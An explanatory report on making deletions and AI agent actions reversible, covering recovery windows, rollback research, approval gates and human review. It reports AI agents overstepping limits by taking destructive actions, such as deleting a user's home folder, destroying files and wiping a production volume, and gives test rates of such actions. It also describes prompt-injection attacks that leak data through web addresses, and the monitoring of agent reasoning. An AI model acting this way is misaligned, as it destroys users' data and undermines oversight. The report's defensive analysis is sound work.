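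Some storage services can lock a copy against changes and deletion for a set time. S3 has a governance mode, in which users with a special permission can remove the lock, and a compliance mode, in which not even the account owner can. The only way to delete a file early in compliance mode is to close the whole account. A locked backup would survive a dismissed administrator who still had every password, but the lock also preserves any corruption already in the backup.

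A program can also save the values it is about to change. If a faulty rule gives 200 patients the wrong phone number, the practice can restore the old numbers without loading last night's backup. The saved values don't help if a reminder about someone's treatment has already gone to the wrong phone.

Suspending an account before terminating it works like soft deletion. The administrator blocks the account but keeps its settings, permissions and files. A mistaken ban then doesn't destroy the owner's data, but the owner still loses access for a time. Sessions that are already open may continue after the block.

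### A deletion from request to log

Suppose the dental practice's program finds on 1 March that a patient has not visited for many years and that the practice no longer has a reason to keep the file. A full design could work like this:

1. Mark (1 March). The program hides the file and records which rule selected it and when it is due for erasure. If the program usually marks about 20 files a month and now wants to mark 2,000, it stops and alerts the manager.
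2. Notify (1 March). The program sends the list to the manager and the dentist, and writes to the patient. Each message explains how to object.
3. Wait (until 31 March). The receptionist can still restore the file.
4. Check for objections (31 March). The program looks for replies, new appointments and lawsuits, and applies the rule again in case the facts have changed. If it can't reach the list of objections, it erases nothing.
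5. Erase (31 March). A second program, with its own credential, removes the file from the database, the search index and the copies on other servers. The last nightly backup containing the file expires about 30 days later.
6. Log (31 March). The practice keeps the file number, the rule, the dates and the name of anyone who approved the deletion. It leaves out the treatment notes, because otherwise the log would be another copy of the file.

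Notification is the weakest step. If the letter goes to an old address, nothing can be inferred from the patient's silence, so the manager should also check a sample of the files. The Home Office could have done this with its list of police records.

Separating the program that marks files from the one that erases them limits the damage a single fault can do. A faulty marking program can hide the wrong files but can't destroy them, provided the erasing program makes its own checks instead of erasing every marked file.

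### A revocation from suspension to decision

When revoking access protects data, the waiting period needs to come after the action instead of before it. For example, a wholesaler's security software might detect at 03:00 that an accountant's login has been used to download 4,000 customer files.

1. Suspend (03:00). The software blocks the account, ends its open sessions and cancels its tokens. It deletes nothing.
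2. Notify (03:01). It alerts the manager on duty and sends a text message to the accountant, who can't read work email any more. The message gives the reason and a number to call.
3. Review (by 09:00). Someone who can see the login records speaks to the accountant and decides whether the download was legitimate.
4. Restore or end. If the accountant was preparing an audit, the reviewer restores the account, confirms that it works and extends any deadline the accountant missed. If a thief had the password, the accountant gets a new one. If the accountant was stealing the files, the company ends the access but keeps the account's contents as evidence.

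The company also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody reviews the case by 09:00. Restoring the account automatically might let a thief back in, while ending it automatically would punish the accountant for the company's delay. A sensible default is to pass the case to a more senior manager and keep paying the accountant in the meantime.

This order suits accounts that can do damage quickly, but not benefit payments, which an agency should review before it stops them.

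### Undoing an agent's steps in reverse

Few AI agents can undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that ways to undo effects on the outside world, such as payments, are even rarer.

One approach is to pair each step with another that compensates for it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply Garcia-Molina and Salem's compensating transactions to groups of AI agents. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Germany with five bookings: the flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, the system cancels the four earlier bookings, starting with the latest:

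$$T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4, C_4, C_3, C_2, C_1$$

Here $T_i$ is a booking and $C_i$ is its cancellation. The sequence matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent has created a customer account and then placed an order in it, the agent has to cancel the order before removing the account.

The system also has to save the confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines, because a language model may fail to retain them over a long task. Even then, the traveller may have to pay cancellation fees, so cancelling compensates for the booking without fully restoring the traveller's original position.

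Chang and Geng tested language models on four scheduling problems that involved no real bookings, such as getting a family to a Thanksgiving dinner after one flight is delayed. Several models broke rules they had been given. One scheduled the host to leave home with the turkey in the oven, although someone had to stay to watch it. The paper describes how SagaLLM corrects such errors but doesn't measure how often its compensating steps succeed, so it is better evidence that models make these errors than that SagaLLM fixes them.

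The reverse sequence works only if the failed step did nothing. An airline may book the flight home, but its confirmation may never reach the agent. The agent would then cancel the other four bookings and leave the traveller with a one-way ticket out of Germany.

### Snapshots before destructive steps

Another approach is to copy data before the agent changes it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves a file's contents before an agent overwrites or deletes it. The agent can't alter the saved copies, and the user can restore them with a command. By default, the system keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days.

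The limit of 100 snapshots could be too low for the worst mistakes. If each deleted file takes one snapshot, an agent that deletes 150 files in a single run could push out the first 50 snapshots before anyone looks. The snapshots also can't undo effects on outside systems, such as a sent email, and Fokou recommends human approval for those. He has implemented the snapshots, but his test with 280 simulated attacks measured how many the system blocked, not how well it restored files.

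*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of letting an agent return to an earlier point in its work. The software saves the files and the agent's conversation at each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point and restart from there with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised one model's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also took 50 runs that had already failed and let the agent continue from the point of failure. It recovered 8% of them without the software and 30% with it.

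One task involved six deliberately damaged test files. An agent ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote them with valid files. Without the software, the agent made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals and it failed the task. With the software, the agent made the same mistake, then rolled back to the point just before it and recovered the original files.

When the software restored the conversation but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, which was worse than restoring neither. This was probably because the agent's record of its work no longer matched the files on disk.

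These results probably overstate how well agents would recover from mistakes in an office. In the tests, a checking program notified the agent of each failure and identified the first requirement it had missed. An agent that deletes the wrong customer's file usually gets no such message. The software also restores only files in the agent's own workspace, and can't undo a request to an outside service.

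A snapshot has to contain everything the task depends on. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a small test in which an agent had to continue a half-finished repair that relied on a database. The agent failed all five runs when the researchers restored only the code changes, but succeeded in four when they restored the whole machine, including the database. *Planarian* (2026) proposes rolling back local files and remote data together, so that both return to the same point in time.

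Restoring everything to an earlier state can erase later work, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment. In *EvoUndo* (2026), restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks where later changes had to survive. Saving only the values that the mistaken action changed worked in all 300 when the later changes were elsewhere in the system, but in only 159 when they affected the same part.

Ordinary rollback can also destroy evidence. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some widely used file systems discard every change made after the restored snapshot, including the ones that would show what went wrong. The paper's design keeps these changes so that an investigator can examine them and a user who rolled back by mistake can recover them.

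### Who should carry out the undo

The agent that made a mistake may be the wrong one to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each attempt to move a file there then destroyed the file. When the user asked the agent to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

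Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need people or systems outside the agent, supported by read-only backups and a journal that records each operation before it happens. AgentRewind's results suggest that an agent can sometimes choose well when to return to a saved version. But the agent didn't need to know the files' actual state to recover them, because separate software, of a kind Gemini CLI lacked, stored the saved versions and restored them.

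### Why the tools have to change

Zhai and colleagues argue that only different tools can make mistakes easier to undo, because even a better model can't reverse an action that has no inverse. They suggest adding commands that compensate for earlier ones, making actions reversible by default, and moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. Railway's decision to keep volumes for 48 hours after any deletion is one such change, and it works no matter which model the customer uses.

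The argument applies only after a mistake has been made. Organisations still have good reason to want a better model, because it might not delete the wrong volume in the first place. But no model is perfect, and a change to a tool protects against the mistakes that remain.

Zhai and colleagues' own experiments test only their method for going back when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. The method returns the agent to just before the first step that conflicts with the new instructions and keeps the earlier work. In tests with simulated tools, another language model rated the results 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for starting again, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting again discarded about 11 completed steps per run, while their method discarded less than one. These results support their way of going back, but the experiments didn't compare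 better tools with better models.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It tested what happens when a tool carries out a command but its confirmation gets lost. An agent that tries again may charge a customer twice. To prevent this, the software can attach a unique number to each command, and the tool ignores any repeat with the same number.

The researchers ran two commercial models on 12 tasks and looked at the runs in which the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong. After a lost confirmation, agents that simply tried again succeeded in 21% of these runs. Adding the numbers raised this to only 33%, because just three of the 12 tasks used tools that checked them. When the researchers made all the tools check the numbers, the models succeeded in 97% of runs and never repeated an action.

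The numbers did not help when a fault interrupted a half-finished change. In four tasks of this type, agents that used them never recovered, while agents that checked the state of the system before trying again recovered in 26% of runs. The tests used imitations of real services and covered duplicate actions, not mistaken deletions. They left out compensating steps because the tools had none. Even so, the jump from 33% to 97% without changing the model is the best measured support for changing the tools.

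### Deletion that must be permanent

A copy that survives deletion can be a problem, because Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases. For example, the right applies if the organisation no longer needs the data, had no lawful basis for using them, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The organisation can refuse if it needs the data for purposes such as meeting a legal obligation or defending a legal claim. It normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can take two more for complex requests.

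The article makes no exception for backups, but removing one person's data from a month of nightly backups is difficult, and editing a backup could damage it. The UK's data protection regulator accepts in its guidance that data may remain in a backup until newer data overwrite them. Until then, the organisation must put the data "beyond use", which means not using them for any other purpose, and must tell the person what will happen to the data.

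Restoring a backup can also bring back a person's erased records. If the dental practice erases a patient's file on 31 March and a few days later restores a backup from 20 March, the file reappears. The practice therefore has to check its deletion log after every restoration and erase any listed files that have reappeared. This is a good reason to keep the log separate from the database.

The practice can avoid this by destroying the file's encryption key, provided that each patient's file has its own. Destroying a shared key would erase everyone's files. Destroying a file's own key works even for locked backups, which nobody can edit. But the practice must keep the keys out of those backups, or restoring a backup would also restore the key. It also has to find any unencrypted copies, such as an X-ray attached to an email.

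### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to obtain their articles.

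The order covered free and paid consumer accounts and many business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June.

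On 9 October Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to keep new data. OpenAI could again erase deleted chats on its usual schedule, except those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The chats it had already saved under the order stayed in storage for the lawsuit.

The court had reason to act quickly, because erasing evidence is irreversible too. But the users weren't parties to the lawsuit, and most had probably never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article. Someone who had described an illness or a divorce and deleted the chat on 20 May could reasonably have expected it to be gone by 19 June. Instead it remained in storage, where lawyers might ask to see it or an intruder might steal it. Even if neither happened, the user's privacy was harmed, because they had lost control over whether the chat existed.

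A shorter recovery window would not have prevented this, since the order also applied to future deletions. The customers who avoided it were mostly those whose data OpenAI never stored. The court could have limited the harm by ordering OpenAI to keep only a random sample of deleted chats with names removed, although the publishers might then have missed some evidence.

### How long the recovery window should be

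A longer window catches more mistakes, but each extra day catches fewer of them, while the cost of keeping the data continues. An organisation should keep deleted data for another day as long as

$$m \times q \times L > c$$

where $m$ is the number of mistaken deletions in the batch, $q$ is the share that people first notice on that day, $L$ is the loss from each one that nobody can recover, and $c$ is the daily cost of keeping the data, including the risk of theft.

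Suppose a company deletes 10,000 customer records, 100 of them by mistake, and each permanent loss costs £200. Customers notice half of the mistakes within a week, 80% within 30 days, 95% within 90 days and 98% within a year. Keeping all 10,000 records recoverable costs £30 a day.

| Longer window | Extra mistakes caught | Loss avoided | Cost of keeping the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days instead of 7 | 30 | £6,000 | £690 |
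| 90 days instead of 30 | 15 | £3,000 | £1,800 |
| 365 days instead of 90 | 3 | £600 | £8,250 |

Of these four options, 90 days is the best. If the records contained medical details and the risk of theft raised the cost to £100 a day, going from 30 to 90 days would cost £6,000 to avoid a loss of £3,000. The company should then choose 30 days.

These figures are hypothetical, but an organisation can estimate the most important one by checking its records for how long people took to report past mistakes. That time depends on how often they use the data. A team notices within hours that its shared calendar is missing, but an accountant may open last year's invoices only when the tax return is due. A 30-day window for invoices would end before most people had a reason to look.

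When people ask for their own data to be deleted, the delay before deletion should be short. They have already decided, and the main remaining risk is that someone else sent the request from a hijacked account. Waiting a few days and sending a message to the owner's phone and recovery address is usually enough to catch that. A company that waits 30 days and then keeps backups for another 90 holds the data for four months after the request.

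## Approval before irreversible actions

When a deletion has no recovery window, the last chance to prevent a mistake is just before the command runs. Software can pause until a human approves the command. This protects the data only if the software correctly identifies irreversible actions and the human notices which ones are mistakes.

### Labels from tool makers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets a tool's maker attach hints about whether the tool only reads data, can destroy data, or interacts with the outside world. According to the standard, these hints are only as trustworthy as their source. A careless or dishonest maker could mark a delete command as read-only.

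Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes of recovery, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and compared the results with the ratings in their registry. Of the registry's 536 tools, 481 had comparable hints, and the two labels differed for 118 of those, about a quarter. The hints put 85 tools in a higher class than the registry did and 33 in a lower one. One cause is that the hints can't indicate compensation, so they never place a tool in R2, the class for actions that someone can make up for.

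Many of these differences have no practical effect, because Waghmare and Sufi's software requests approval for everything at R2 or above. The hints and the registry disagreed on whether approval was needed for only 61 tools. For 41 of them, an agent relying on the hints would have asked for approval when the registry did not require it. For the other 20, it would have gone ahead without asking, and the registry classes 14 of these as irreversible.

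Some of the registry's ratings may be wrong. In his AI-assisted review, Sufi agreed with its draft rating for only 75 of 148 tools, and rated 67 higher and six lower. The biggest change was in R1, the class for actions that an agent can reverse exactly and may therefore take without asking. Sufi put only two of the sampled tools there, compared with the registry's 31. The ratings differed partly because of different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could undo it. An organisation that adopted Sufi's stricter ratings would have to approve far more actions.

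A single label for each tool is also too coarse, because the effect depends on the command. The registry therefore has rules that put narrowly defined, harmless commands in a lower class. Even these rules are hard to write. A database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes the data. Waghmare and Sufi's software applied its rules correctly in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks don't test whether the rules are right.

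According to OpenAI, one of its GPT-5.6 models had full access to a user's computer and tried to make a setting called HOME point to a temporary folder. It then mistakenly deleted the user's home folder, where people keep most of their files. A program that checked only the wording of such a command could classify it as routine cleanup. To classify it correctly, the program would have to check which folder HOME pointed to at that moment.

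### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied their software to 2,158 recorded runs from two existing test suites to measure how often it would interrupt an agent. In 1,209 runs, the agent had an ordinary task. In the other 949, the testers had also planted hostile instructions in the material the agent worked with. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

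They compared several rules for when to ask for approval. The simplest is to ask before any action that isn't a read. To prevent leaks, their own guard also treats any action that could send information outside as irreversible once an agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Attack actions flagged, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a request, of 770 |
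|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask about everything except reading | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| The same guard, with web visits counted as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The last row shows that all 11 of the guard's additional catches come from its treatment of web visits. Opening a web page can send information as well as retrieve it, because the address can contain data. If a hostile instruction makes an agent open an address that contains a customer's phone number, the owner of the website receives the number.

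A guard that asked for approval before every action would also have flagged 29 of 29, so the more useful result is that this guard would have made only nine more requests than the simple rule in the harmless runs. Both rules would still interrupt people often. The guard would have asked about more than one in five of the agent's calls in the harmless runs, and at least once in 651 of the 770 runs that had succeeded.

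Saving a copy before each change could reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent needs no approval for changes it can reverse. In this test, it avoided only one request in the harmless runs. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for a private copy, and 14 of those were in the runs with hostile instructions. An agent that mostly edits private files might benefit much more.

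All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Waghmare and Sufi had to decide which action caused each attack to succeed. No human answered the requests, and the replay kept counting past points where a refusal would have changed the rest of the run. The replay shows which actions the software would have sent to a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would have stopped them.

### Searching for a way back

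Before allowing an action, software can try to work out how to undo it instead of looking up a fixed label. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that does this for customer service agents. Someone first lists how to reverse each tool's effects, such as which command cancels a booking made by another. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR checks the database's current state and searches the list for a sequence of steps that would undo the change.

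Each step in that sequence gets a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse gets the list author's confidence in that entry.
- An inverse that works only under a condition, such as before a deadline, gets the same score if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't.
- Compensation gets a lower score to reflect what it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.
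- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, gets zero.

The score of the whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score, which is the lowest of the step scores, is below 0.80. Using the minimum prevents harmless steps from offsetting a dangerous one. If nine steps score 0.99 and one scores zero, the average is 0.89, which would pass, but the minimum is zero, so POLAR blocks the action.

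POLAR never tests the sequence it finds, so a high score is a prediction that depends on the list. If the list includes a way to cancel a payment but omits the email that the payment triggers to a third party, POLAR may approve an irreversible action. Approval also depends on the cutoff. Of 979 sequences that passed, about 11% scored 0.81 and would have failed at a cutoff of 0.85. About a third would have failed at 0.90.

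Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. They measured reward, a score for how well the agent completed its tasks.

| Tasks | Models whose mean reward rose | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

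The gate raised the reward in eight of the 18 combinations. It helped the four weaker models on airline tasks and often hurt the stronger ones. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had blocked its attempts to return delivered goods 150 times because a return has effects outside the shop's system. Returns are hard to reverse, but many customers ask for them.

On airline tasks, blocking almost every change worked about as well as the full version of POLAR. One variant restricted POLAR to exact inverses, and the airline list contained none, so the gate refused nearly every change. One small model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Each version had its own baseline run, so the difference means little, but the test provides no evidence that searching for an inverse helped. The weaker models may have done better simply because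 the gate stopped them from making changes.

Reward also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, since nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked actions would have been harmful or unauthorised. The gate's clearest advantage is that it gives a reason for each refusal. A manager who sees that POLAR blocks every return can correct the list or send returns to a human.

### How often agents attempt something destructive

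Whether an action needs approval also depends on which model takes it. AI developers publish *system cards*, reports on how a new model behaved in tests, and several published in 2026 covered destructive actions.

Anthropic ran two such tests on Claude Mythos Preview. The first, which Anthropic calls a "dedicated synthetic-backend evaluation", uses simulated systems so that the model can't damage real ones. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third party's notes on the card, the model failed in 0.8% of cases, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

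The second test started from real sessions at Anthropic in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs without permission. The testers cut each transcript just before that action and let Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, continue from there. Another language model judged whether the next action was destructive. *Claude Code*, from the same set of notes, reports destructive actions in about 15% of cases for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.6 when the transcripts came from Opus 4.6. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives 18–25% and 40–48%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both report that Mythos Preview took destructive actions much less often.

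The rates in the second test are much higher because, in every session, a model had already made a serious mistake. They are a poor guide to everyday work, but they suggest that a model may handle such a situation badly even if it rarely gets into one.

Later cards give less specific summaries. Anthropic describes reckless and destructive actions as "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goals. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office settings for actions such as unauthorised transactions and data loss. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was "significantly less likely" to take them.

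Newer models are not always safer in this respect. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took more "severity level 3" actions than GPT-5.5 did. This level covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, including some deletions of data. An organisation that upgrades its agent therefore shouldn't relax its approval rules until it has tested the new model on its own systems. Developers choose their test conditions, so a failure rate of 0.8% in a simulation doesn't mean that 0.8% of a customer's deletions will be mistakes.

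### Why people approve mistakes

If a developer's agents complete 40 tasks a day and request approval as often as Waghmare and Sufi's guard did in the harmless runs, the developer gets about 63 requests a day. If one request in 500 is a mistake, the developer receives a mistaken request about every eight working days, and someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99.8% of the time. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which gives the developer even less reason to read each request.

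People also tend to trust software too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), cites two studies of this. Fussey and Murray found that London police officers judged live facial recognition reliable about three times as often as was justified. Green and Chen found that people were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score.

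A reviewer who knows the subject well can still miss errors. Sufi co-wrote the paper on recovery classes, but he approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. The proposals included errors, such as putting a browser tool in the no-effect class despite an option that lets it write a file. This is a single case, which the paper reports openly, but a reviewer is in a similar position when an agent sends a long list of files to delete.

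Some reviewers notice a mistake and still don't correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers had formal authority to change the result but rarely did. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so. The advisers' handbook also warned that the system recorded every change, according to the Dutch draft. A trainer had told staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

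The opposite of automation bias is *algorithmic aversion*, in which people reject correct results because they distrust the software. In the weighing rule for prior review, automation bias lowers the share of mistakes reviewers catch, and aversion raises the share of correct actions they block. Training that only warns staff about trusting software may reduce automation bias but increase aversion.

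These cases show how review fails, but not what share of mistaken deletions a reviewer would catch. That share probably varies a lot between a database administrator who gets one request a month and a moderator who gets one every few seconds.

### What meaningful review requires

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the final version of its guidance on 23 July 2025 to help organisations decide when a human's involvement is real enough that a decision no longer counts as solely automated under the GDPR. In its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority states that human intervention must be more than symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, describes the guidance as a set of examples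 and questions for organisations. The March draft details what reviewers need.

The approver first needs information, including facts that the software doesn't have. In one of the draft's examples, a program draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. For a deletion, the request should state how many records the agent wants to delete, whether they are production data, when someone last tested a backup, and whether the command would delete the backup too. These facts should come from the system that holds the data. The agent at PocketOS had assumed its deletion would affect only a test environment, and would presumably have repeated that assumption in a request for approval.

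A reviewer can't take in hundreds of data points, so more information is not always better. Order also matters because people tend to hold on to what they see first. A reviewer who reads "probable fraud" before the facts may read those facts as evidence of fraud, and even a red risk score can suggest guilt. An approval screen could therefore show the files and their last date of use before the agent's reason for deleting them.

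Reviewers also need time. The draft sets no minimum, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns that daily targets can lead to rushed reviews. It quotes research on content moderators who typically had only a few seconds per item. If the developer with 63 requests a day spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take more than three hours. No developer will do that for long, so the organisation has to reduce the number of requests before it can expect careful reviews.

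Competent reviewers understand the decision, know roughly how the software reaches its results, and can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. One question in the draft is whether they could make the decision without the software. A receptionist at the dental practice may know that a patient still comes in for treatment, but not that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. When no one person knows enough, the draft suggests a team, such as the receptionist and a database administrator.

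Finally, reviewers need the power to refuse. In another of the draft's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for changing the system. A refusal must also take effect. At Discord, staff cleared accounts but the bans stayed in place. Under the draft, organisations should check the quality of reviews without punishing honest mistakes, since reviewers will stop overruling the software if they fear being blamed for it.

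Large public bodies can struggle to show that they meet these conditions. Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, reports the authority's concern that human review after an automated selection was not always meaningful, or that the administration had not been able to prove it was. An organisation could keep such proof by recording what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and why the reviewer agreed.

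### Testing the reviewers

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance calls for monitoring that includes how often reviewers override the software. Overrides are easy to count, but a low rate is hard to interpret. If reviewers refuse one deletion in 1,000, the agent may rarely make mistakes, or the reviewers may be approving requests without reading them.

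The draft suggests several ways to test whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. An organisation can plant misleading results and see whether reviewers reject them. It can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's answer, or mix in random cases that the software did not select, so that reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious. When testing reviews of deletions, the organisation has to make sure that approving a planted mistake doesn't delete any records.

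Planted mistakes give a direct estimate of $d$, the share of mistakes that review catches. In the benefits agency example, review is worthwhile if it catches at least about one mistake in six. If the agency plants ten mistakes and reviewers catch three, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 60%, so review may still fall below that threshold. If they catch 20 out of 50, the range narrows to about 28–54%, and the agency can be fairly confident that review is worthwhile.

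The agency should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, without revealing which cases are planted. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers read more carefully, because they can expect a mistake every week or so instead of a few times a year. But according to the draft, monitoring can also discourage people from openly questioning the software, so the agency should use the results to improve the process rather than to rank staff.

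### A prompt, a second approver or a block

An approval prompt works best when the person asked knows something the software doesn't. If an agent is about to delete a whole table, for example, the user can say whether they meant to delete one record or all of them. The prompt should describe one specific action, and the deletion should not go ahead if nobody answers. One version of POLAR instead looks for a word of agreement in the customer's recent messages. Kang and colleagues have not validated this method, and a customer who wrote "yes" to a different question might appear to have approved a cancellation.

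Approval prompts should be rare enough that people read them. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that actions someone can compensate for could run within a budget approved in advance. For example, a travel agency might allow its agent to incur up to £50 a day in cancellation fees and require approval only above that. Under their policy, actions that the agent can reverse exactly need only a notice afterwards.

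A second approver is necessary when the first may not be trustworthy. Muneeb Akhter would have confirmed any prompt Opexus's databases showed him. If Opexus had required another administrator to approve the deletion of a production database, he would at least have had to deceive or recruit someone else. This safeguard works only if the two administrators don't share a password, and one of Sohaib's claims suggested that people at Opexus shared passwords.

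Two approvers can also catch more honest mistakes, provided they judge independently. If each misses half of the mistakes, together they miss a quarter. In the £1,000,000 archive example, a second reviewer would prevent a further £2,500 of expected loss for about £50 of staff time. But if the second reviewer agrees just because a colleague has already approved the deletion, the extra review prevents nothing. The software should therefore hide the first answer until both people have decided. Requiring two approvals also blocks more correct actions. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of them, 19% will fail to get both approvals. This is tolerable for a deletion that can wait a week, but not for dozens of routine requests a day.

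A hard block makes sense when an agent's current role gives it no legitimate reason to take an action. An agent that works on test data never needs to delete a production volume, so an approval prompt would only let someone approve the deletion by mistake. The same applies to erasing backups or deleting far more records than usual in one run. POLAR's results in retail illustrate the downside of blocking actions that people need. Where there is a legitimate need to delete records, the organisation can block permanent deletion but let the agent hide them, and a human with a separate credential can erase them later.

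Some blocks depend on software that evaluates the agent's behaviour as it works. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs such as destructive changes the user did not request, and can pause or end the activity. This may catch mistakes that nobody thought to list in advance. But OpenAI is investigating whether the reasoning of more capable models is becoming harder to monitor. A fixed limit in the database or hosting service doesn't depend on reading the agent's reasoning, so the most valuable data should have one even when the agent is monitored.

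An urgent account suspension should take effect without a confirmation prompt. Permanently closing the account and erasing its contents should require a second person's approval, because those steps can wait. When a human reviews a decision to stop a benefit, the agency should give the reviewer the claimant's side of the case as well as the software's result.
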